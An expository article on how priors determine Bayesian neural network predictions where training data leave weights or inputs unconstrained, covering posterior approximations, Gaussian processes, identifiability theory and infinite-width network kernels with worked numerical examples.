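# What the prior decides when training data do not constrain a Bayesian neural network

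## Bayesian prediction with a neural network

A neural network is a function f(x; w), where x is the input, such as an image, and w is a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. The architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and the operations between them, determines which functions the network can express, and the weights pick out one of them. Ordinary training searches for a single setting of w that fits a set of examples, and the network uses that setting for every later prediction. The Bayesian approach treats w as unknown and assigns a probability to every setting. The examples change these probabilities, and a prediction is an average over all the settings, weighted by their probabilities.

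The reason for this extra work is that a finite set of examples rarely determines a single function. Many networks can fit the same examples but give different predictions for other inputs, and training only one network does not reveal those differences.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

The calculation starts from a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights that the modeller fixes before seeing the labels. The usual choice is an independent Gaussian for each weight, with mean zero and variance α²:

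$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2 I), \qquad \log p(w) = -\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\alpha^2} + \text{constant}$$

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This weight-space prior makes small weights more probable than large ones and treats the weights as independent. Combined with an architecture, it implies a function-space prior, because a random draw of weights gives a random function. In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wilson (2020) stresses that even a vague prior over weights becomes a structured prior over functions when combined with, for example, a convolutional network, the standard design for images.

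A vague prior is not necessarily neutral. In *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Fortuin (2021) objects that the standard Gaussian prior concentrates probability on a thin spherical shell, which seldom reflects what the modeller knows. For example, with a million weights of variance 1, the length ‖w‖ of a random draw is almost always within two or three units of 1,000. Practically no draws land near w = 0, even though the density is highest there.

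Next comes the likelihood, the probability of the training labels if w were the true setting. For a dataset D of n input-label pairs, with the labels independent given the inputs,

$$p(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

For a classifier, each factor in the likelihood is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For a numerical target with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the log-likelihood is the sum of squared errors divided by −2σ², plus a constant.

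*Bayesian Neural Networks* (Charnock, Perreault-Levasseur and Lanusse, 2020) uses a dice example to show both the use and the danger of the likelihood. Ten dice are rolled and show nine ones and one six. If the dice are fair, the probability of this result is about 0.000017%. If each die lands on one 90% of the time and on six otherwise, it is about 38%. If nine of the dice can only land on one and the tenth can only land on six, it is 100%. Somebody who only maximises the likelihood must accept the last explanation with complete confidence, however odd it is. A prior can make that explanation less probable because it is odd.

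Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

A setting of the weights has high posterior probability if it is reasonably probable under the prior and fits the data. The denominator p(D) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. It does not depend on w, so it only rescales the posterior, but it is also a score for the whole model, including its prior.

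The posterior predictive, or Bayesian model average, is the prediction itself. For a new input x\* with unknown label y\*,

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions from every setting of its weights w, in proportion to each setting's posterior probability. Some of the resulting uncertainty comes from noise in the labels, which no amount of learning removes (a blurred photograph may be ambiguous to anybody). The rest comes from ignorance about w, which more data can in principle reduce.

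### One network, several, or all of them

Most practitioners never compute this average. They look for the MAP solution (maximum a posteriori), the single weight setting with the highest posterior density:

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_w \left( \log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w) \right)$$

With a Gaussian prior, the second term penalises the squared length of w, so MAP estimation is ordinary training with weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that this penalty drives to zero any weight that does not improve the fit. MAP estimation therefore sets such weights to the peak of the prior, whereas the posterior predictive averages over the prior's entire spread. In a million dimensions, typical draws from the prior lie far from its peak.

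A deep ensemble is intermediate between using the MAP solution alone and averaging over the whole posterior. The practitioner trains the same architecture several times from different random starting weights and averages the resulting networks' predictions equally. To compare the three methods, suppose only three weight settings were possible, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that for some photograph they give "cat" the probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. The MAP solution predicts cat with probability 0.9. The posterior predictive is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.59. An ensemble with one member at each setting would give 0.5.

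Researchers disagree about whether a deep ensemble counts as Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that it is approximately Bayesian because separate training runs settle in different regions of good fit, so their average covers more of the posterior than many methods called Bayesian. They add that a Bayesian model average assumes that a single setting of the weights is correct, rather than a blend of several, and averages only because the data do not yet determine which one.

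On the other side, D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, observe that exploring many solutions does not guarantee sampling them from the right distribution. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes ensembles as a very rough Monte Carlo estimate of the posterior, but grants that they typically outperform carefully designed Bayesian methods. The dispute hardly matters for making good predictions, but it matters a good deal for finding out what a prior implies, because each ensemble member is roughly a MAP solution and sets the weights that the data do not constrain as a MAP solution would.

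### Approximating the posterior

The integral over w has no closed form for a neural network, so every reported posterior predictive rests on some approximation. Three families recur.

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density, computes each step from the full training set, and records the particle's position at intervals as a sample of w.
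- Stochastic-gradient sampling replaces the full training set with small random batches and adds noise to the steps, which makes it far cheaper but biases the samples.
- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussians that treat the weights as independent, and adjusts the member of that family until it lies as close as possible to the posterior.

Sampling methods then replace the integral by the plain average of the predictions at the sampled weights.

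HMC is the reference standard because its samples converge on the true posterior if it runs long enough, but this takes an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on 512 specialised processors for a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The run took as much computation as over 60 million ordinary training passes through the data and yielded 720 usable samples. They compared independent runs to check whether HMC had run long enough. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, pooling the runs added almost no spread beyond that within a single run. For some individual weights it added far more, so the runs had sampled different regions of weight space while producing largely similar predictions.

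The same study compared the methods that need less computation with HMC. Deep ensembles came about as close to the HMC predictions as a standard form of stochastic-gradient sampling did, and closer than standard variational inference. All of them differed visibly from HMC even where they predicted well, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a method has found the posterior.

Sampling has since become faster. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, contend that newer samplers, started from already trained networks, take about as long to run as the training. In one of their comparisons, on a small regression task, 35 separately trained networks were needed to match the predictive score of a single sampling chain. Their paper argues in favor of sampling, and most of the applications it cites use networks with millions of parameters, far fewer than the largest current models have.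 They also concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network with a realistic amount of computation. Any experiment on the effect of a prior therefore leaves some doubt about whether the prior or the approximation produced the result.

### A prior over functions without weights

There is a class of models in which this doubt disappears, because the posterior has an exact formula. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The modeller specifies it by a mean function m(x), often zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A large covariance means that learning the value at x tells a lot about the value at x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

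$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

in which the covariance falls with distance at a rate set by the length scale ℓ.

Suppose the labels y are function values plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k\* the vector of kernel values between the new input x\* and each training input, and m the vector of prior means at the training inputs. The posterior for f(x\*) is then Gaussian, with

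$$\text{mean}(x^*) = m(x^*) + k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} (y - m)$$

$$\text{variance}(x^*) = k(x^*, x^*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

The mean is the prior mean plus a correction based on how far the training labels differ from it, with most influence from training inputs that the kernel ties closely to x\*. The variance is the prior variance minus a reduction that depends on how closely the kernel ties the training inputs to x\*. The labels do not appear in the variance formula, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, the uncertainty at x\* depends only on where the training inputs lie.

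An example with m = 0, ℓ = 1, σ² = 0.01 and a single training label of 2 illustrates the formulas. At distance 1 from the training input, the kernel value is 0.61, the posterior mean is 1.20 and the variance has dropped from 1 to 0.64. At distance 3, the kernel value is 0.011, the mean is 0.02 and the variance is 0.9999. The label therefore determines the prediction close to the data, but three length scales away the prediction is almost the same as the prior. Gaussian processes are directly relevant to neural networks because very wide networks with suitable random weights become Gaussian processes.

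### What the data can leave open

The prior can still matter when there is a lot of training data. Wilson describes the posterior as collapsing onto the weights that maximise the likelihood as data accumulate. But Fortuin notes that the theorem people usually cite to show that the prior's influence disappears, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, has regularity conditions that many applications violate. In a neural network, the data may leave some weights undetermined or some parts of the input space uncovered.

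One can often change a neural network's weights without changing its predictions on the training inputs. Sometimes its predictions on all other inputs stay the same too. For example, in the network f(x) = w₁w₂x, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ gives the same function. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) lists several such symmetries, including swapping two hidden units along with their connections. These symmetries make sampling harder. Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), distinguishes them from cases where two weight settings give different functions that agree on every training input. This happens throughout networks with more weights than the data can determine.

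The clearest example comes from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The corner pixels are black in every image, so their value is always zero. In a network whose first layer connects every pixel to every hidden unit, a weight on a corner pixel always multiplies zero during training, so the training images provide no information about it. Izmailov and colleagues show that the weight's posterior is therefore the same as its prior. The weight affects the output only for images with a bright corner, which the training set does not include, and for those images the prediction depends on a value that comes from the prior alone. Changing this weight is an example of an unconstrained direction, which is a change of weights that alters no training prediction.

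The other gap concerns the inputs. A network returns an output for any input of the right format. In Miani's example, a classifier for cats and dogs still returns an answer when given a picture of a pizza. Unfamiliarity makes a Bayesian average uncertain about an input only if functions that still fit the data disagree there. This happens with a squared-exponential kernel, but not with every model. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) describes a model class that contains only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. If g generated the data, a modest amount of data from a narrow range rules out h. The posterior predictive then has no uncertainty about g at any input, including inputs nothing like those in training.

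Functions that fit the training data equally well can also disagree on ordinary inputs. Suppose that in every training photograph the cats are indoors and the dogs are outdoors. One function classifies by the animal and another by the background, and both fit every label, but they give opposite answers for a photograph of a dog on a sofa. The training data leave this prediction unconstrained, and a million more photographs of indoor cats and outdoor dogs would not change that. Something else must determine the answer, and the question is what that is and whether it could be what the designer of the classifier intended.

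## The part of the prior that data never update

In a Bayesian model, the prior determines whatever the labels do not settle about the dog on the sofa. A short derivation shows which part of the prior does this.

### Splitting a prediction into two factors

Let f_X denote the function's values at the training inputs, and f\* its value at a new input x\*. A draw from the function-space prior produces all these values together, so the prior over them is a joint distribution, p(f_X, f\*) = p(f_X) p(f\*|f_X). The second factor is the prior distribution of the new value once the values at the training inputs are known.

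The likelihood compares the labels with the function's values at the training inputs and with nothing else, so p(D|f\*, f_X) = p(D|f_X). Bayes' theorem then gives

$$p(f^*, f_X \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid f_X)\, p(f_X)}{p(D)}\; p(f^* \mid f_X) = p(f_X \mid D)\; p(f^* \mid f_X)$$

and integrating over the training values leaves the distribution of the new one:

$$p(f^* \mid D) = \int p(f^* \mid f_X)\; p(f_X \mid D)\; df_X$$

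D'Angelo and Henning write the Gaussian process prediction in this form, but the derivation also holds for a Bayesian neural network of any width, because the weights affect the likelihood only through the network's outputs on the training inputs. The labels enter the prediction only through p(f_X|D). The other factor, p(f\*|f_X), is the prior's conditional distribution, and observing labels does not change it.

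The earlier Gaussian process example had one training label of 2, noise variance 0.01, and a new input one length scale from the training input. The posterior for the function value f_X at the training input has mean 1.98 and variance 0.0099. Given f_X, the prior's conditional for the function value f\* at the new input has mean 0.607 f_X and variance 0.632. Averaging this conditional over the posterior for f_X gives a mean of 0.607 × 1.98 = 1.20 and a variance of 0.632 + 0.607² × 0.0099 = 0.636, which agrees with the direct formulas. A million more labels at the same training input would remove almost all of the 0.004 contributed by uncertainty about f_X but leave the 0.632 unchanged.

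Labels at new inputs, by contrast, add values to f_X and so change the conditional distribution. If the modeller also knew the function's exact value at a second input, one length scale farther from x\* on the same side, the conditional variance would fall from 0.63 to 0.55. The prior also determines the size of this reduction, through the covariances between the three function values.

The prior alone determines the rule that turns training values into a distribution for the new value, but the training data can still affect an unconstrained prediction. In the example, the label moved the mean at the new input from 0 to 1.20. The prediction equals the prior p(f\*) only when f\* is independent of f_X under the prior, because then p(f\*|f_X) = p(f\*) and the integral has no effect.

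### Complete dependence and complete independence

D'Angelo and Henning's model class of two functions, g and h, is the case of complete dependence. The value at any one training input determines which function is correct, and therefore determines f\*. Suppose g equals 0 everywhere, h equals 1 everywhere, and the labels come from g with noise of variance 1. Each label then adds an average of 0.5 to the log-odds in favour of g. Twenty labels typically give odds of around 22,000 to 1 for g, and these odds apply at every input.

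This confidence is justified only if the model class contains the true function, as D'Angelo and Henning assume. If the true function matched g within the training range but differed from g outside it, the posterior would be just as confident outside the range, and wrong. The prior gives probability zero to every function except g and h, and no data can raise a probability of zero.

If the prior treats a function's values at different inputs as independent, labels for some inputs don't change the predictions for the others. For example, a Boolean function of three variables assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Suppose the prior gives each of them probability 1/256 and the labels are free of noise. Labels for seven inputs leave two functions, which disagree on the eighth, so the predicted probability of a 1 there is still 1/2. With d variables,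 labels for m distinct inputs leave 2^(2^d − m) functions, and half of them give 1 at any unseen input.

A uniform prior over Boolean functions sets the output at each input by an independent fair coin toss, so f_X carries no information about f\*. If there are eight inputs and the labels for seven of them are all 0, the probability that the eighth output is 0 is still 1/2. A different prior might split half its probability equally between the two constant functions and spread the other half evenly over all 256 functions. The all-zero function then has prior probability 1/4 + 1/512 = 129/512, and the only other function that fits the seven labels has 1/512. The probability that the eighth output is 0 becomes 129/130, or about 99%. Both functions fit the labels perfectly, so the difference between the two predictions comes entirely from the prior.

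Neural networks fall between these cases. The architecture and the weight prior together determine how strongly the training values constrain the rest of the function, as Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) emphasise in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*

### Two features that always agree

A model with only two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, can have a direction that the data don't constrain. Suppose x₁ codes for the animal in a photograph, x₂ codes for the background, and the two are equal in every training example. The output on the training data is then (w₁ + w₂)x₁, which depends only on the sum of the weights. Even if there is enough data to establish that w₁ + w₂ = 1, raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount changes no training prediction.

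Give the weights independent priors, N(0, a) for w₁ and N(0, b) for w₂. The sum has prior variance a + b, and its covariance with w₁ is a. The standard formula for conditioning one Gaussian variable on another gives

$$E[w_1 \mid w_1 + w_2 = 1] = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{Var}[w_1 \mid w_1 + w_2 = 1] = a - \frac{a^2}{a+b} = \frac{ab}{a+b}$$

The mean of w₂ is b/(a + b), and its variance equals that of w₁. Each cell below gives the mean and variance of the prediction for one input (x₁, x₂).

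| Prior variances | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 2 |
| a = 4, b = 1 | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| a = 1, b = 4 | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | −0.6, 3.2 |

With the same data, the animal gets most of the credit under the prior in the second row, and the background gets most of it under the prior in the third. When the two features are equal, as in training, all three priors give the same prediction with no uncertainty. The MAP solution splits the credit in the same proportions but has no variance, so it doesn't show that the split was arbitrary.

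The last column shows the two ways a prior can act. The prediction at (1, −1) is w₁ − w₂, which does not appear in the likelihood. With equal variances, this difference is independent of the sum under the prior, so the prediction keeps its prior distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. With a = 4 and b = 1, the difference has a prior covariance of 3 with the sum, so learning the sum from the labels moves the mean of the difference from 0 to 0.6 and cuts its variance from 5 to 3.2.

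The variance of w₁ approaches its limit quickly as labels are added. If a = b = 1 and each label at the input (1, 1) has noise of variance 1, the variance of w₁ falls from 1 before any labels to 0.67 after one and 0.52 after ten. After a thousand, it is within 0.001 of its limit, 0.5.

A modeller can choose between these rows without noticing, through the choice of units. Recording the first feature in units half the size doubles every value of x₁. A prior of variance 1 on the weight of the doubled feature gives the same distribution over functions as a prior of variance 4 on the original weight, so changing the units alone moves the credit from 0.5 to 0.8.

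Making the prior vaguer does not help either. Multiplying a and b by 1,000 multiplies the variance by 1,000 but leaves the means unchanged, since they depend only on the ratio of a to b. A completely flat prior over both weights is improper, meaning its total probability is infinite, and the posterior here is improper too. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the general condition for a proper posterior under an improper prior. The posterior of the part that the data inform must be proper, and so must the prior's conditional distribution for the rest given that part. The second requirement fails in this example because a flat prior spreads without limit along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1.

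### Equal fit preserves the prior odds

When the rivals are separate hypotheses rather than points on a line, the result is simpler still. For two hypotheses h₁ and h₂, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{p(h_1 \mid D)}{p(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid h_1)}{p(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{p(h_1)}{p(h_2)}$$

If each training label is equally probable under two hypotheses, their likelihood ratio is 1 for any number of examples, so the prior odds never change. Odds that start at 3 to 1 in favour of "classify by the background" stay at 3 to 1.

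Data can change the probabilities of two hypotheses without changing the odds between them. *Identifiability of structural characteristics* (San Martín, 2018) discusses an example from Wechsler, Izbicki and Esteves, the search for a plane that has crashed in one of several regions. Suppose there are three regions with prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that a search of the first region would find the plane 80% of the time if it were there. If that search fails, the probabilities become 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33. Both unsearched regions are now more probable, but the odds between them are still 3 to 2. After ten failed searches of the first region, the probabilities are practically 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and searching there again would not help decide between the other two.

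Searching the second region would change the odds. Similarly, a single labelled photograph of a dog indoors could settle the question about cats and dogs. If the function that classifies by the animal gives the correct label probability 0.99 and the function that classifies by the background gives it 0.01, the odds change by a factor of 99 in favour of the first function. Any amount of data that both functions predict equally well would leave the odds unchanged.

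Even unlimited data may not settle whether the second feature matters at all. Suppose the modeller gives probability 50% to the restriction w₂ = 0, with w₁ drawn from N(0, 1), and 50% to the unrestricted model with a = b = 1. Unlimited data determine only that w₁ + w₂ = 1. The density of that value is 0.242 under the restriction and 0.220 without it, so the probability of the restriction rises from 50% to 52% and no further. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) studies mixture priors of this kind and describes cases in which the limiting probability of the restriction is never zero or one.

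### Solutions that fill a region of weight space

A network's weights are continuous, and any single setting of them has probability zero. What has a probability is a region. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, write the posterior probability of a region U, within the space W of all weights, as

$$p_n(U) = \frac{Z_n(U)}{Z_n(W)}, \qquad Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n \ell_n(w)}\, p(w)\, dw$$

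where ℓₙ(w) is the average negative log-likelihood over n examples, usually called the loss. The exponential is simply the likelihood. A solution's share of the posterior is therefore the prior mass near it, weighted by fit.

A solution's prior mass depends on the width of the region it occupies as well as the prior density there. Suppose one solution occupies an interval of width 0.01 where the prior density is 2, another occupies an interval of width 0.1 where the density is 0.5, and both fit the data equally well throughout. Their prior masses are 0.02 and 0.05, so the second solution gets 71% of the posterior. The MAP solution is still in the first interval because the density is higher there.

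Real solutions do not have sharp edges. The fit gets gradually worse as the weights move away from the best setting, and with more examples the likelihood penalises a given shortfall more heavily. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give an approximation for large n, due to the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, for a region around a best-fitting setting u:

$$-\log Z_n(U) \approx n\, \ell_n(u) + \lambda(u) \log n$$

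The local learning coefficient λ(u) is lower when the region of good fit around u is broader. If solutions u and v have equal loss, the first term cancels, and the odds in favour of u grow in proportion to n^(λ(v) − λ(u)). For example, if the loss rises quadratically in two directions around v (λ = 1) but in only one direction around u (λ = 1/2), the odds grow as the square root of n, so going from 100 to 10,000 examples multiplies them by 10.

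This is consistent with the rule that equal fit preserves the prior odds, because that rule applies only to hypotheses with exactly equal likelihoods. Each region also contains functions that fit slightly worse than its best one, and these lose weight faster in one region than in the other. The number of examples determines how close to the best fit a function must be to keep appreciable weight, and each region's share of the posterior depends on how much prior mass it has that close.

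For the same reason, the posterior can favour a broad solution over a more accurate one until there are enough examples. Suppose the broad solution has a loss higher by 0.01 per example and a local learning coefficient lower by 5. At 1,000 examples, its worse fit lowers its log-odds by 10, but its breadth raises them by about 35, so the posterior strongly favours it. Above around 4,200 examples, the posterior favours the more accurate solution. These figures leave out the smaller terms of the approximation. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues caution that the theory describes the Bayesian posterior, and that ordinary training may not reach the weights the posterior favours.

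### Why the prior does not wash out

With enough data, the prior stops mattering wherever the data distinguish between settings of the weights. The log-likelihood accumulates with every example, while the log-prior is fixed. If one setting fits better than another by an average of δ per example, its advantage after n examples is about nδ, which eventually exceeds any finite difference in log-prior. Along an unconstrained direction, δ is zero, so nδ remains zero for every n and the prior alone determines the relative probability of the settings.

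The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which the prior's influence vanishes as data accumulate. Under these conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a width that shrinks as 1/√n, for any prior whose density is positive and continuous around the true parameter value. Two of the conditions are that the data can distinguish the true value from every other value, and that the log-likelihood curves downwards from it in every direction. The two-feature model violates both. Its likelihood has a ridge along which w₁ + w₂ is constant, so the posterior has no single peak to shrink to, and the curvature along the ridge is zero.

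The theorem does apply to the sum w₁ + w₂. As data accumulate, the influence of a and b vanishes from the posterior for the sum and from every prediction that depends only on the sum. Two modellers with different priors will therefore come to agree on all inputs of the kind seen in training, but at (1, 0) one will still predict 0.5 and the other 0.8. A test set from the same source as the training set cannot reveal this disagreement, because it contains only inputs on which they agree.

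San Martín quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 distinguished problems caused by the variability of finite samples from problems that would remain with infinitely many observations. Results showing that a prior's influence fades as data accumulate deal with the first kind. They become relevant to an unconstrained prediction only if the training data change in kind, for example if labelled examples start to come from near the new input. The value f\* is then tied to values that the labels measure, and if the function is reasonably smooth, the prior's influence on f\* fades as more of these examples arrive.

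### What statisticians have made of unidentified parameters

Statisticians studied this subject long before Bayesian neural networks existed. They call a parameter identified if different values imply different distributions for the data. In the two-feature model, the sum of the weights is identified but the separate weights are not. San Martín and González (2010) report in *Bayesian identifiability* that Joseph Kadane held in 1975 that identification is a property of the likelihood and is the same from the classical and Bayesian points of view.

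On this view, a prior can create identification only by ruling values out entirely, which San Martín and González call a dogmatic restriction. For example, data with mean |a| cannot reveal the sign of a. A prior that gives positive values 99.9% probability leaves the sign unidentified, but one that gives negative values zero probability identifies it. The class containing only g and h is an extreme case of such a restriction. However, Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that a non-degenerate prior, one that does not concentrate on a single value, can sometimes identify a parameter that frequentist theory classes as nonidentified.

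Statisticians have disputed for half a century whether this is a problem. Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". The longer passage, which Gustafson quotes in *Concluding Thoughts*, already contains the central identity. If a parameter does not appear in the likelihood, its conditional distribution given the other parameters is the same before and after the data. Unless the prior makes it independent of the other parameters, its marginal distribution will usually change, because the data change the assessment of the others. In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, Poirier (1998) agrees that the analysis is always possible with a proper prior, but replies that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the marginal prior and posterior are identical.

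San Martín and González extend the objection with a medical example. A diagnostic test of unknown accuracy comes back positive for 20% of a population. If the test is perfect, 20% of the population has the disease, but if it is right 90% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, only 12.5% does. The data determine only the rate of positive results, so any posterior for the true rate of disease also depends on prior beliefs about the test. San Martín and González want analysts to warn their readers of this. Both sides accept the same formula, so much of their disagreement is over whether to call the result learning.

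San Martín and González recommend merging hypotheses that the data cannot distinguish and reporting only their combined probability. This is sensible if the aim is to interpret a parameter. But a classifier that has to label the dog on the sofa cannot merge them, because they give opposite labels and the prediction depends on how the probability is divided between them.

Data often narrow an unidentified quantity to a range without fixing its value, and statisticians then call the quantity partially identified. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, describes how, with infinite data, the posterior for the identified part shrinks to a single point, while everything else keeps its prior distribution conditional on that point. He asks whether the resulting distribution over the range is useful, or whether the prior has settled its shape in advance. One of his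 examples is a randomised trial in which some patients never take the treatment and others always take it, whatever their assignment. Nobody observes how the first group would respond to treatment or how the second would do without it, so even unlimited data narrow the average effect only to an interval.

In that example, conditioning properly on the interval gave the true effect a density typically about 15% higher than cutting the prior off at the interval's ends. Using the rest of the information in the data raised it by another 2.4%. The shape is therefore not wholly fixed in advance. But Gustafson acknowledges that he drew the true effects from the same prior he used for the inference, so the example shows a gain only when the modeller's prior is right.

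The two-feature model becomes partially identified if the weights cannot be negative. If both weights have the same exponential prior and the data establish that their sum is 1, w₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the sum is 3, w₁ is uniform between 0 and 3. The data determine this range, but the distribution is flat because of the prior. This fits the general result in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) that the support of the posterior converges to the true identified set, while the posterior's shape continues to depend on the prior.

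Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, derive a large-sample approximation to such posteriors and use it to compare Bayesian credible sets with frequentist confidence sets. In the example with non-negative weights, the central 95% credible interval for w₁ runs from 0.025 to 0.975, although the values it excludes fit the data exactly as well as those it includes. A 95% confidence set has to cover the true value 95% of the time wherever that value lies, so with unlimited data it must include all the values between 0 and 1.

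## What a Gaussian prior on weights implies about functions

Anyone who puts independent Gaussian priors on a network's weights also chooses the conditional distribution p(f\*|f_X), which predicts the function's value at a new input from its values at the training inputs. Researchers rarely write this distribution down. It has an exact formula for infinitely wide networks. For networks of ordinary size, researchers draw random weights and look at the resulting functions.

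### One very wide hidden layer

Take a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of H units, and a single output:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\, h(u_j \cdot x + c_j)$$

Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant bias c_j and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function h. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a bias b. Every weight and bias has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero. The variance is σ_b² for the biases, σ_w²/d for the input weights u_j, and σ_w²/H for the output weights v_j.

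Radford Neal showed in 1996, as D'Angelo and Henning recount, that this prior becomes a Gaussian process as H grows. Each term of the sum has mean zero because v_j does, and the terms are independent draws from one distribution. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many such terms is approximately Gaussian. The argument also works for the function's values at several inputs together, as a Gaussian process requires. The mean is zero and the kernel is

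$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, E\left[h(u \cdot x + c)\; h(u \cdot x' + c)\right]$$

where the average runs over the random weights u and bias c of a single hidden unit. The covariance between f(x) and f(x′) is large if the units with large values at x also tend to have large values at x′.

Dividing the variance by H keeps the output from growing with the width. If each v_j had variance 1 instead of 1/1,000, the output of a network with 1,000 hidden units would typically be about 32 times as large. Henning and colleagues point out that the match with a Gaussian process holds only for zero-mean priors whose variance scales as 1/H. In a one-dimensional regression, D'Angelo and Henning used HMC to sample the posterior of the same network, once with the variance scaled by width and once with it fixed. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainties were very different. "A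 standard Gaussian prior" can therefore mean many different priors over functions, depending on the width of the network.

### Deeper networks

With more hidden layers, the same argument applies one layer at a time. Two groups, Lee and colleagues and Matthews and colleagues, extended Neal's result to deep networks in 2018. The weighted sums that enter the first hidden layer have the kernel

$$k^0(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \frac{x \cdot x'}{d}$$

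and the kernel after each further layer follows from the one before it:

$$k^l(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, E\left[h(z)\, h(z')\right]$$

Here z and z′ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and k^(l−1) gives their variances and covariance. For each pair of inputs, only these three numbers pass from layer to layer, and no weights appear in the calculation.

Many networks use the ReLU activation, h(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. In this case the average has a closed form:

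$$k^l(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi} \sqrt{k^{l-1}(x,x)\, k^{l-1}(x',x')}\, \left(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\right)$$

The cosine of the angle θ is the correlation between the two inputs under the previous layer's kernel, which is k^(l−1)(x, x′) divided by the square root in the formula. A larger θ means a lower correlation.

Adding hidden layers changes how much each label affects predictions at other inputs, though the modeller may have added them for other reasons. In a network without biases, for example, two perpendicular inputs of equal length start with a correlation of 0. The correlation rises to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. An exact label of 2 at one of these inputs would therefore move the mean prediction at the other from 0 to 0.64 with one hidden layer, and to 1.74 with ten.

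### How two kernels extrapolate

If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies every hidden unit and the output by c. This holds for every setting of the weights, so the prior variance of the output grows with the square of the input's length. An input ten times as long has a hundred times the variance. By contrast, the squared-exponential kernel gives every input the same prior variance.

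With one-dimensional inputs and no biases, every function that a network with one hidden ReLU layer can express consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Under the infinite-width prior, the two slopes are independent. The table uses the earlier Gaussian process example, with its single label of 2 and the training input at x = 1. The ReLU network's kernel is scaled so that its prior variance there is also 1. Each cell gives the posterior mean and variance of the function value.

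| New input | ReLU network, no biases | Squared-exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98, 0.01 | 1.98, 0.01 |
| 2 | 3.96, 0.04 | 1.20, 0.64 |
| 10 | 19.8, 0.99 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.27, 0.98 |
| −10 | 0.00, 100 | 0.00, 1.00 |

The models agree at the training input. At x = 10, the ReLU network predicts a value near 20, give or take about 1, because the label almost determines the slope of the right-hand line, while the squared-exponential process returns to its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1. At x = −10, the label affects neither model's prediction, but the ReLU network's standard deviation is 10 times the squared-exponential process's.

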